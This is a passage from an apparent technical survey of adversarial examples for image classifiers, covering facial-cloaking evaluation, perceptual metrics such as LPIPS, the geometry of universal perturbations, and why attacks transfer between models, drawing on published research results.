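The main cause was the change in pixel grid, not the cropping away of part of the perturbation. The aligned crop samples the face about 1.28 times as finely as the shrunken photograph, so a pattern tuned to one grid weakens on the other. In the optimisation problem, Φ should include every step between the photograph and the feature vector, but these methods had left some out. Including the alignment step added 24 to 58 percentage points of protection on unseen recognisers and a commercial system. LowKey,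 an earlier tool, had included this step, but later methods dropped it.

Parlayıcı and colleagues also found a fault in the thresholds for deciding when two faces match. Many of the methods used the same four copied constants, which should let about 1% of strangers through but let through 2.3% to 5.4% on whole images. With corrected thresholds, two published results for impersonation, in which a photograph has to match somebody else, fell by more than half. Facial cloaking can work in 2026, but most published rates were measured on inputs that a deployed recogniser would never receive.

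### Measuring visual difference with a network

Another way to measure visible difference is to use the features of a neural network and fit them to human judgements. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected a large set of judgements about which images look alike. Distances between deep features predicted them much better than earlier measures did, including when the network had learned without labels. Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), has this form, which *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) writes out:

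LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (F̂ₗ(x) − F̂ₗ(x′))‖₂².

The outer sum runs over several layers l of the network, and the inner sum runs over the Hₗ by Wₗ positions in each layer. At each position, F̂ₗ is the vector of activations scaled to length 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry of the difference by its own weight from wₗ, and the human judgements determine those weights.

LPIPS is itself a feature distance, so an attacker can manipulate it like any other. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes a search for perturbations that maximise LPIPS while changing no colour value by more than 5% of its range. The perturbed picture looks the same as the original to a person but is far from it by LPIPS. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports a related failure when metrics are used to rank two distorted pictures by how close they are to an original. An imperceptible change to one of the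 distorted pictures often reverses the metric's ranking but not the human one.

These errors matter when researchers use LPIPS as an attack's budget, as some have since 2020. If the network inside LPIPS and the network under attack both respond strongly to the same invisible patterns, an LPIPS budget excludes some perturbations that a person wouldn't notice, and the attacked network looks more robust than it is. Some other measures don't use a trained network. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) derives one from how well simple linear prediction works within each image.

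The choice of distance measure changes which perturbation an attack finds. In *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, Čermák and Adam (2021) used an image generator to alter handwritten digits so that a classifier output a chosen wrong digit. Minimising the L2 distance gave an average L2 distance of 16.8 and an average Wasserstein distance of 1.83. The Wasserstein distance measures how far brightness has to move across the picture to turn one image into the other. Minimising it instead reduced its average to 0.12 but raised the average L2 distance to 24.0. By eye, the second set still had fewer grey smudges around the digits.

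An attack can use an image generator while also limiting how much each pixel changes. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) alters the compressed code from which part of the Stable Diffusion generator rebuilds a photograph, and penalises every colour value that moves by more than 16/255. The resulting changes are smooth and spread over wide areas, unlike the fine noise of pixel attacks. Some values can still exceed 16/255 despite the penalty, so these perturbations are not strictly comparable with ones that stay within that limit.

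### Which directions are cheap

For a small δ, the Jacobian J at x gives the feature change to first order:

Φ(x + δ) ≈ Φ(x) + Jδ.

If we measure both the visible change and the feature change by L2 length, we can solve the trade between them exactly using the singular value decomposition of J. This decomposition gives perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, ..., matching perpendicular feature directions u₁, u₂, ..., and a singular value σᵢ ≥ 0 for each pair. A step of length 1 along vᵢ moves the features by σᵢ along uᵢ, so σᵢ is the amplification factor for vᵢ. By convention, σ₁ is the largest.

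The ideal Fawkes problem, with an L2 budget in place of DSSIM, asks for the largest feature change from a δ of length ε. The squared feature change is the sum of σᵢ²(vᵢ·δ)² over all the directions. This cannot exceed σ₁²ε², and it reaches that value when δ lies entirely along v₁. So the best perturbation is εv₁, the top singular vector scaled to the budget. J depends on x, and so does v₁; a direction that many inputs share would be a candidate for a universal perturbation. (With an L∞ budget, some best δ changes every colour value by the full ε, as in the linear case.)

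The guided problem asks for a particular feature change t = Φ(g) − Φ(x) at the lowest cost. If some δ achieves Jδ = t, the shortest one is

δ = J⁺t, the sum over i of [(uᵢ·t)/σᵢ] vᵢ.

J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J. The sum leaves out directions with σᵢ = 0 because any part of δ along them would add length without changing the features, so the shortest solution has none. Because each term is divided by σᵢ, a feature change of a given size takes a smaller perturbation along a strongly amplified direction than along a weakly amplified one.

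The weighted problem accepts an imperfect match:

minimise ‖Jδ − t‖₂² + λ‖δ‖₂².

Setting the gradient to zero gives (JᵀJ + λI)δ = Jᵀt, which is the formula for ridge regression, a standard method that fits a linear model while keeping its coefficients small. Along each uᵢ, the solution achieves a fraction σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) of the desired change. This fraction is close to 1 where σᵢ² is much larger than λ and close to 0 where it is much smaller. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches J⁺t.

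Suppose a network has two input numbers and two features, with J = diag(10, 0.5). A change in the first input number changes the first feature by ten times as much, and a change in the second changes the second feature by half as much. The readout adds the two features with weights (1, 1), and the answer changes once their sum has risen by the margin, which is 1.

| What the attacker minimises | Input change δ | Length of δ | Feature change Jδ | Length of Jδ |
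|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature change | (0.05, 1) | 1.00 | (0.5, 0.5) | **0.71** |
| Input change | (0.0998, 0.0050) | **0.10** | (0.998, 0.002) | 1.00 |

The shortest feature change that reaches the boundary is (0.5, 0.5), which points along the readout's weights and gets half the rise from each feature. Producing it requires a large change in the second input number, because the network shrinks that change by half. The shortest input change, and so the smallest visible one, gets almost the whole rise from the first feature. It is only a tenth as long as the input change needed to produce (0.5, 0.5), although the feature change it causes is about 1.4 times as long. Someone who could perturb the activations directly, without going through an image, would choose (0.5, 0.5).

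Ridge regression gives a compromise. With t = (0.5, 0.5) and λ = 1, it changes the features by (0.495, 0.1), which is 99% of the first component and 20% of the second. δ is about 0.21 long, a fifth of the length needed for the full match, but the sum rises by only 0.595 and the answer stays the same. An attack limited to small perturbations can therefore make most of its possible progress towards a guide without crossing the boundary.

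In general, the smallest input change that crosses the boundary points along Jᵀw, where w holds the readout's weights. By the chain rule, this vector is the gradient of the score, so the change is the same as DeepFool's single step. In terms of singular vectors, Jᵀw is the sum of σᵢ(uᵢ·w)vᵢ, so a direction vᵢ contributes if the network amplifies it and the readout uses the result. If the weights were (0, 1), changing the first input number would not affect the score despite its tenfold amplification, and the smallest successful δ would be (0, 2).

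The best perturbation also depends on how visible each change is. Suppose that a change in the first input number is 40 times as noticeable as an equal change in the second. Measured per unit of visible change, the amplification factors become 10/40 = 0.25 and 0.5, so the second is now larger. The least visible δ that crosses the boundary is now (0.02, 1.6), mostly in the second number. An adversarial perturbation can cross the boundary with little visible change where the network's sensitivity is high relative to a viewer's, so an attacker who uses a poor measure of visibility can pick the wrong directions.

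These solutions hold only while J stays nearly constant over the length of δ. To test this condition, Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet with its first-order approximation at the source image, solved the guided problem under the same L∞ limit, and measured the result's distance from the guide in the real network. The distance never fell below 80% of its starting value, whereas the full attack reached 12% at FC7 with a budget of 10 steps. One Jacobian therefore cannot account for close feature matches. The full attack recomputes the gradient as it goes, so it can follow directions of strong amplification that do not exist at the starting point.

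### Feature distance in standard and robust networks

If nearby features meant similar content, matching a guide's features would require making the source resemble the guide. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this with ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet and on a reduced version of it. They used the activations just before the readout as Φ, drew two images at random, and changed one to minimise the feature distance between them. Unlike Sabour and colleagues, they set no limit on δ.

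In the standard network, the search ended with features nearly identical to the guide's and an image that still looked like the source, even though nothing in the problem favoured a small δ. Gradient descent matched the features before it had changed the picture much, as one would expect if some invisible patterns have large amplification factors.

In networks adversarially trained with an L2 budget, the same search instead turned the source into a picture that shared the guide's main visible features, though it was not an exact copy. The search also worked when it started from pure noise and when the guide came from a class the network had never seen. Researchers have since used such searches to build whole training sets.

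Engstrom and colleagues then limited the L2 length of δ. The standard network's features still came close to the guide's while the picture stayed near the source. In the robust network, the features matched poorly until the limit was much larger than the one used in training. Even under a tight limit, parts of the guide became visible in the picture.

We would expect adversarial training to make a model amplify invisible patterns less within the training budget. It is a stronger result that features remain hard to match even with perturbations well beyond that budget. The optimiser is probably not broken, because the same kind of search approached the guide's features once the limit was loose enough. However, there may still be a small perturbation that gradient descent cannot find.

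## One perturbation for many inputs

Two numbers define a universal perturbation: the budget ε, and the share η of inputs on which it may fail. The single fixed δ must satisfy

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and P(answer for x + δ ≠ answer for x) ≥ 1 − η,

where x is a random image of the kind that the model handles. The fooling rate is the share of images whose answer changes. This is not quite an error rate, because an image that the model already misclassified counts as fooled if its wrong answer changes. An attacker who has such a δ needs no gradients for a new image and only has to add δ to it.

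### Building δ from single-image steps

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such perturbations out of DeepFool steps. Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and a set of sample images, and goes through the images one at a time:

- If the current δ already changes the answer for image x, move on to the next image.
- If it does not, run DeepFool from x + δ to find the smallest extra step that crosses the decision boundary, and add that step to δ.
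- If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector inside the budget. For L∞ this means clipping each entry, and for L2 it means shrinking the whole vector.

A step that fools the model on one image can restore the right answer for another, so the algorithm makes several passes over the sample and stops when the fooling rate on it reaches a target. It does not look for the smallest universal perturbation. Shuffling the images produces a different δ each time, and five perturbations found this way for GoogLeNet were nearly perpendicular, with pairwise cosines of at most 0.1.

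The sample held 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, and the test set held 50,000 others. With an L∞ budget of 10 brightness steps out of 255, the fooling rate on the test photographs was 93.7% for VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet and between 77.8% and 84.0% for four deeper networks. With an L2 budget of 2,000, about 4% of a typical image's norm, the rate was between 82.0% and 90.3% for all six. The rates on the sample and on the test photographs never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points. A δ computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 photographs still fooled the network on more than 30% of the test set, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no photograph in that sample.

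Each perturbation also changed many predictions on the other five networks. The table gives fooling rates in per cent for the L∞ budget, with a column for each network that supplied δ and a row for each network under attack.

| Network under attack | δ from CaffeNet | δ from VGG-F | δ from VGG-16 | δ from VGG-19 | δ from ResNet-152 | δ from GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | **93.3** | 71.8 | 55.8 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 43.8 |
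| VGG-F | 74.0 | **93.7** | 63.4 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 39.9 | 42.1 | **78.3** | 73.5 | 47.0 | 39.2 |
| VGG-19 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 73.1 | **77.8** | 45.5 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 63.4 | 58.0 | **84.0** | 45.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 47.7 | 48.4 | 56.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 | **78.9** |

The rates above 70% between different networks all come from pairs with similar designs (VGG-F with CaffeNet, and VGG-16 with VGG-19). Rates for the other pairs range from 39% to 64%.

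Any change of this size will alter some answers, so these rates need a baseline. At an L2 length of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of the images, while a random vector fooled it on 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried a perturbation made for one image, the sum of the single-image perturbations over the whole sample, and the average ImageNet photograph. All of these fooled the network much less often than the universal perturbation did at comparable lengths.

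One likely reason the sum does poorly is that the perturbations cancel. In a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest perturbations for the two classes point in opposite directions, so their sum can be close to zero. The algorithm also adds up single-image steps, but it computes each one from an image that δ has already shifted and skips images that δ already fools, so its steps can build up in one direction.

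### Boundaries that face the same way

In the geometric explanation, the smallest perturbation that changes the model's label for an image x, written r(x), is perpendicular to the decision boundary near x. If the boundary is flat there, adding a fixed perturbation δ moves x across it once the component of δ along r(x) exceeds ‖r(x)‖, the distance to the boundary.

Suppose first that the normals near different images are unrelated. In a space with about 150,000 dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. If n flat boundaries lie at distance 1 and have perpendicular normals, δ needs a component of 1 along each normal to cross them all, so its length is √n. To cross the boundaries for 85% of 50,000 images, δ would have to be more than 200 times as long as the distance to a single boundary.

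Random noise has to be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary, where d is the number of input values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put that noise length at about 20,000 for most images, so the distance is about 50. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is about 40 times the distance, but only a tenth of the length random noise needs. So if the boundaries are flat, their normals must be related.

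To measure this, the team scaled r(x) to length 1 for many images, made these vectors the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values, which indicate how strongly the normals concentrate along particular directions. The values fell quickly for CaffeNet but slowly for a matrix of random unit vectors. Most of the normals therefore lie largely in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image.

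If this subspace makes universal perturbations possible, even a random vector inside it should fool many images. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled nearly 38% of a new set of images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. The algorithm reaches 85% because it selects a particular direction within the subspace.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved a theorem for the flat case. Suppose that every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, and that an m-dimensional subspace contains at least a fraction a of the length of almost every normal. Then there is a δ with

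‖δ‖ ≤ √(2.718 · m) / (η · a)

that changes the answer on a share of at least 1 − η of the images when one either adds it or subtracts it. With m = 100, a = 1 and η = 0.2, the limit is about 82 times the distance to the boundary, however many pixels the image has. The theorem has to allow subtraction because a δ that pushes one class of a two-class linear classifier across the boundary pushes the other class away from it.

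In a linear classifier with L classes, the normal to each decision boundary is the difference between two classes' weights, so the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions. In deep networks, the normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes. The limit that flat boundaries place on the length of a universal perturbation is then too high to fully explain why real universal perturbations are short.

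### Boundaries that bend towards the data

A step parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, but it can cross a boundary that bends towards the image. Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 straight ahead and comes closer by κs² at a sideways distance s. A sideways step of length 1/√κ reaches it with no component along the normal. With κ = 0.01, the step is 10 times the distance to the boundary. A step in the opposite direction works equally well, so one fixed vector can fool images for which the flat theorem would require choosing a sign.

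The second theorem in the 2017 analysis builds on this. Its condition is, in essence, that for almost every image the boundary bends towards the image at a rate of at least κ along most directions in one shared m-dimensional subspace. The bending must continue over the whole length of the perturbation. If β is the share of directions in the subspace where this fails, there is a universal perturbation with

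‖δ‖ ≤ (1/κ) · √(2 ln(2/η) / m) + 1/√κ

and a fooling rate of at least 1 − η − β. The second term is the sideways step. The first allows for a δ that happens to point slightly away from the boundary, and it shrinks as m grows because a random vector in a larger subspace is closer to perpendicular to any given normal. For κ = 0.01, m = 100 and η = 0.2, the limit is about 31 times the distance to the boundary. The theorem puts no condition on the normals.

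Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the condition on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the matrices of second derivatives at boundary points near 100 training images and took the m directions with the largest positive curvature. Near 1,000 validation images, the boundary was also strongly curved towards the data along random directions in the subspace spanned by these m directions, as long as m was small. It was almost flat along random directions in the whole image space. Universal perturbations from the 2016 algorithm also lay along strongly curved directions, although that algorithm does not measure curvature.

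Random vectors from the curved subspace fooled nearly 85% of the validation images, at a fifth of the length at which random noise fools most of them. The 2016 algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images instead of 100. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did not reach these rates. This is good evidence for the curved account, because the theorem predicted a new way of making universal perturbations and the method worked on images that weren't used to choose the subspace.

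The subspace also explains why retraining on universal perturbations helps so little. A network that learns to resist a few directions in the subspace is still vulnerable along the others. In the 2016 experiments, five further rounds of training on images that carried such perturbations reduced VGG-F's fooling rate from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second cycle the rate was 80.0%, and more cycles did not bring it below 76.2%.

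Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. The boundaries of these classifiers consist of flat pieces, so their curvature is zero or undefined at every point. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) points out that these curvature measurements compare gradients a small distance apart, which in effect smooths the boundary. The measured curvature therefore describes how the orientation of the flat pieces changes over a short distance.

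### What averaging keeps

An ordinary attack can also produce a universal perturbation if it averages its objective over many images. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the images' gradients. Components that the gradients share add up, while components that vary from image to image tend to cancel.

Take three images with three input values each, and suppose that the loss gradients are

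g₁ = (1, 2, −1), g₂ = (1, −1, 2), g₃ = (1, −1, −1).

Their average is (1, 0, 0). To first order, a δ of length 1 along it raises each image's loss by 1. The best δ of length 1 for the first image alone points along g₁ and raises that image's loss by 2.45, but it lowers the second image's loss by 1.22 and leaves the third's unchanged. The universal perturbation raises each image's loss less than a perturbation made for that image would, but it works on all three. In real data the other components do not cancel exactly. If they vary independently, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of images n grows, while the shared component keeps its size.

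Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, applied the same idea to a network's features. They looked for the δ of fixed norm that maximises the sum of ‖J(x)δ‖, raised to a fixed power, over a batch of images. If both norms are L2 and the power is 2, the solution is the top singular vector of the matrix formed by stacking the images' Jacobians. For a single image, this is the solution from the previous section. The objective ignores signs, so a δ can score highly even if it moves different images' features in opposite directions.

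With an L∞ budget of 10 brightness steps and only 64 images, their perturbations fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was still 56%, and batches larger than 64 added little. Such small samples would not work if each image contributed mostly new directions. Later work has varied the objective. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) also limits how many entries of δ can be nonzero. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) optimises δ against changing pairs of models and data instead of one frozen network.

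The directions that images share are a small part of what makes each image vulnerable, so averaging discards much of what a single-image attack uses. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, measured this loss with targeted perturbations and ten broad ImageNet classes. They gave images random new labels and added perturbations aimed at those labels, so the perturbation was the only clue to the label. Networks trained on these images classified ordinary photographs with 74.5% accuracy when the perturbations were made for single images and 23.2% when they were universal, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy had already fallen to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on 16 images.

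### The same directions do the classifying

The geometric account locates the shared directions but does not explain what the network uses them for. Jetley and colleagues looked for these directions separately for each class by averaging second derivatives at points on the boundary between that class and the others. They then moved images along each direction and recorded the class scores.

Moving images of other classes far enough either way along a positively curved direction brought them into the class in question. Moving images along negatively curved directions took them out of it, and moving them along flat directions had no effect over a wide range. The curve of score against distance had almost the same shape for different images and differed mainly in height. The score is therefore approximately the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the image's component along the direction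 and one that depends on everything else, so a fixed δ can have a similar effect on very different images.

This also explains why universal perturbations in a 2016 study sent most images into a few "dominant" classes, although the algorithm did not target any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that these classes occupy large regions of image space. Jetley and colleagues attribute the pattern to the link between particular directions and particular classes.

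In a further test, they deleted every part of an image outside a chosen subspace and ran the network on what remained. The network kept much of its accuracy when the subspace consisted of a fairly small number of strongly curved directions, but little when it consisted of the flattest ones. Perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the universal algorithm were concentrated in the subspaces useful for classification. When they confined DeepFool to less useful subspaces, it needed much larger perturbations.

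Some overlap is inevitable, because a direction that never affects the scores is useless for both classification and attack. It is more informative that the network relies on so few directions, and that accuracy along the most important ones was nearly the same on training and test images. These directions help classify new photographs, so the vulnerability is not overfitting in the usual sense.

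Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing the directions must reduce accuracy. They shrank photographs from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarged them again before AlexNet classified them. DeepFool's fooling rate fell from 100% to 32.75%, and accuracy on unperturbed photographs fell by about two percentage points. But the fooling rate rose to 88.95% when the perturbations were made three times as long, and to 97.65% when they were made ten times as long. This argument applies to filtering the inputs of a trained network. Adversarial training can lead a network to use different directions, so the experiment doesn't show that every robust network must be less accurate.

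Results with the same first-order perturbations leave open whether curvature causes steep scores or is only a sign of them. Jetley and colleagues repeated the deletion test with singular vectors of stacked DeepFool perturbations, which approximate the normals, and obtained the same pattern of accuracy. They suggest that strongly curved directions are also those with steep scores over a wide interval. This is consistent with the LeNet result, because the deletion test measured classification, while the LeNet experiment measured how well random vectors fool the network.

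### The perturbation as a feature

If certain directions stand for classes, a universal perturbation should resemble evidence for a class even without an image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). They gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and their sum as three separate inputs, then correlated the full lists of class scores. With a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the sum's scores followed the perturbation's and had almost no correlation with the image's. In this sense, the perturbation acts as the dominant feature and the image as noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the image, but by less.

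By contrast, a single-image perturbation on its own produced scores that had little in common with those for the altered image. It works only when added to the image the attacker made it for. The main analysis used one photograph, but a further experiment supports it. If images act only as background noise to a universal perturbation, an attacker should be able to compute δ from unrelated pictures. Zhang, Benz and colleagues did so, and their targeted perturbations performed about as well as those computed from the original training data.

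When Park and colleagues amplified targeted universal perturbations, parts of the patterns looked like the target class, with shapes such as dog and cat heads and car outlines. The patches that most resembled the target were also the most effective. Shifting a single-image perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success to chance, while shifted universal perturbations kept some of their effect.

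Their universal perturbations made other networks output the target class less often than single-image perturbations did. By contrast, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes universal perturbations as more transferable. The disagreement may come partly from the test, since making a new network output a chosen class is harder than making it change its answer at all.

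### Why the directions are shared

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations have low rank, which seems at first to explain the shared subspace. To first order, the smallest perturbation for an image is a combination of rows of the Jacobian J(x) of the class scores. This matrix has one row per class, so the perturbation lies in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, that is at most 1,000 dimensions out of about 150,000.

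But J(x) depends on x, so the proof gives each image its own small subspace and does not show that the subspaces of different images overlap. The paper's singular value analysis treats each perturbation as a grid of pixels, so it measures structure within one perturbation, not similarity between perturbations for different images.

The attack experiments test more directly whether useful directions are shared across images and models. Liu and colleagues trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs data) on gradients from auxiliary images and a reference model. They then restricted an attack on a different model to directions the autoencoder could produce. The median L2 size of the perturbations fell from above 10 to about 4 or less, so useful directions do carry over to new images and models to some extent. However, the autoencoder may also help by producing smoother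 patterns than the random vectors of the original attack, and comparing only with that attack cannot separate the two effects.

If one short δ crosses the boundary near most images, those boundaries must have something in common, so finding that they share normals or curvature partly restates what needs explaining. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the common element is edge detection. Their perturbations resemble the patterns that most excite edge detectors in GoogLeNet, and perturbations computed from layers near the input tended to work better. All photographs contain edges, so a δ that adds false ones could disturb any of them. This is a guess from visual resemblance, and it does not explain why false edges should push images towards particular classes. Training may be part of the answer, since gradient descent provably produces universal perturbations in some two-layer networks.

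## One perturbation for many models

Researchers test a universal perturbation by keeping δ fixed and changing the image, and test transfer across models by keeping the image and δ fixed and changing the network. The transfer rate is the share of images on which a δ computed on the surrogate succeeds against the victim. Published rates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, partly because some pairs of networks have more in common than others and partly because researchers define success differently.

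### What a transfer rate counts

Suppose a victim model classifies 75% of the unaltered images correctly, and a transferred perturbation makes it misclassify a fifth of those. If the images it already got wrong stay wrong, it now misclassifies 40% of the images, but the perturbation caused only 15 percentage points of that. An experimenter would report a rate of 40% if they counted every misclassified image, but 20% if they counted only images the victim originally classified correctly.

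Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common conditions. They counted every misclassified image, including any the model would have misclassified without an attack. This matters most for one adversarially trained model. The gradient-based attacks scored between 39.7% and 49.7% against it, and between 17.7% and 91.4% against an ordinary network, Inception-v3. Most of the 40% is therefore probably the adversarially trained model's normal error rate on unaltered images. When the attacks had to produce one chosen class, all but one succeeded against this model on at most 0.3% of images.

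Targeted attacks transfer less often against ordinary networks too. One attack, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing the gradient, made VGG-16 misclassify 96.8% of the images. The targeted version made VGG-16 output a chosen class on only 27.2%, even though it took 300 steps instead of ten. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an arbitrary wrong answer would match the target about one time in a thousand. A high targeted success rate is therefore much better evidence than a high untargeted one that two networks respond to a perturbation in the same way. The strongest targeted attack that Wang and colleagues tested produced the chosen class on 80.5% of images with VGG-16 and 41.5% with a vision transformer.

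The transfer rate also depends on the perturbation budget. Transfer experiments on ImageNet often allow 16/255, four times the usual budget for measuring robust accuracy, so the same victim can have both a high transfer rate and high robust accuracy. Some experimenters pass the altered image to the victim as unrounded numbers, which an ordinary 8-bit file cannot store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the image in a standard format before testing it.

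### Overfitting to the surrogate

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues computed every perturbation on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentage success rates of five untargeted attacks. Like ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and compute how the patches relate.

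| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| Ten steps with momentum and neighbouring gradients | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 |
| Ten steps towards a flat maximum | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |

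The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. Repeating it in ten smaller steps doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on all the other networks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the attack exploits details of the surrogate that other networks lack, much as an overfitted model learns accidental details of its training data. The plain ten-step attack recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow the fine structure of ResNet-50's loss much more closely than a single step.

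Part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbations. The one-step attack moves every colour value by the full 16 brightness steps. The ten-step attack moves each value by 1.6 at a time, so a value changes by the full 16 only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If three of the ten steps go the other way, the value ends 6.4 from where it started. Both perturbations obey the same L∞ budget, but the ten-step one is usually shorter in L2. The experiment does not separate this effect from overfitting.

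The last three attacks in the table smooth the gradient. Momentum adds a running total of earlier gradients to the current one, so components that keep changing sign largely cancel. Another method also takes gradients at random points near the current image and uses their average to correct the direction. The attack in the last row searches for a region where the surrogate's loss is high throughout. Such a region is more likely than a narrow peak to overlap with a region of high loss on the victim.

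With the same surrogate and budget, these changes raise the rate on ViT from 7.5% to 68.4%. Another attack, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, reaches 90.6%. A low rate from a single attack is therefore weak evidence that two networks share few vulnerabilities.

### A first-order account

Let g be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image, and h the gradient of the victim's loss at the same image. With an L2 budget, the best single step on the surrogate is

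δ = εg/‖g‖.

To first order, this step changes the victim's loss by

h·δ = ε‖h‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine of this angle is the gradient alignment. An attacker with access to the victim could step along h itself and raise the loss by ε‖h‖, so the alignment is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves.

A similar result holds for L∞, where the step is ε·sign(g) and the victim's loss changes by ε times the sum of hᵢ·sign(gᵢ). If the two gradients have the same sign at 55% of the colour values, and agreement is no more common where h is large, the transferred attack raises the loss 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 times as much as a direct attack would.

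An alignment of 0.1 is far above chance, even though it means that the gradients are about 84 degrees apart. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d. For an ImageNet photograph, with 150,528 values, that is 0.0026, so 0.1 is 39 times as large. Random noise is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, while a perturbation with positive alignment raises it.

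A large perturbation can cross a model's decision boundary even if it is only weakly aligned with the shortest direction to that boundary. In the measurements behind universal perturbations, the L2 distance from a typical ImageNet photograph to the decision boundary is about 50, with colour values from 0 to 255. A perturbation that changes every value by 16 has an L2 length of about 6,200. If the victim model's boundary were flat, this perturbation would cross it with a cosine of only 50/6,200, or about 0.008, to the shortest direction.

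However, the linear approximation is poor over such a distance. The one-step attack fails on half of the images even on ResNet-50 itself, where its direction is the best possible to first order. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of models than for predicting a transfer rate.

The formula also helps explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other. The alignment is the same whichever model is the surrogate, but the increase in loss also depends on the victim's gradient norm. If A's gradient norm is ten times B's, a perturbation from B raises A's loss ten times as much as a perturbation from A raises B's. The surrogate's gradient norm has no effect, because the attacker rescales δ to the budget.

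The same account explains why smoothing helps. Suppose that each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a model-specific part of length 3, and that all these parts are perpendicular. Each gradient then has length √10, and the alignment is 1/(√10 · √10) = 0.1. Suppose the attacker then averages the surrogate's gradient over nine nearby points. If the shared part stays the same while the surrogate's specific part varies independently, the specific part shrinks from 3 to 1, and the alignment rises to 1/(√2 · √10), or 0.22. Averaging over more points cannot raise the alignment above 1/√10, or 0.32, because the victim's specific part remains. In a real network, gradients at nearby points are not independent, so the gain from nine points would be smaller.

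Attackers can also average over surrogate models, just as a universal perturbation averages over images. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks at once instead of ResNet-50 alone, the success rate of a basic momentum attack rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues developed and tested this account in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* In slides for the paper's 2019 presentation, Demontis explains the two factors in the formula separately: the size of the victim's gradient gives the increase in loss under a direct attack, and the alignment gives the share of that increase a transferred attack achieves.

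The paper adds a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. Two complex models of the same design, trained on different samples of data, may have noticeably different loss surfaces. An attack on one can stop at a local peak that the other lacks, and so fail against the other. A simpler model has a smoother and more stable loss, so the attack is more likely to find a direction that also works on other models. This is the overfitting from the previous experiments, described in terms of the surrogate instead of the attack.

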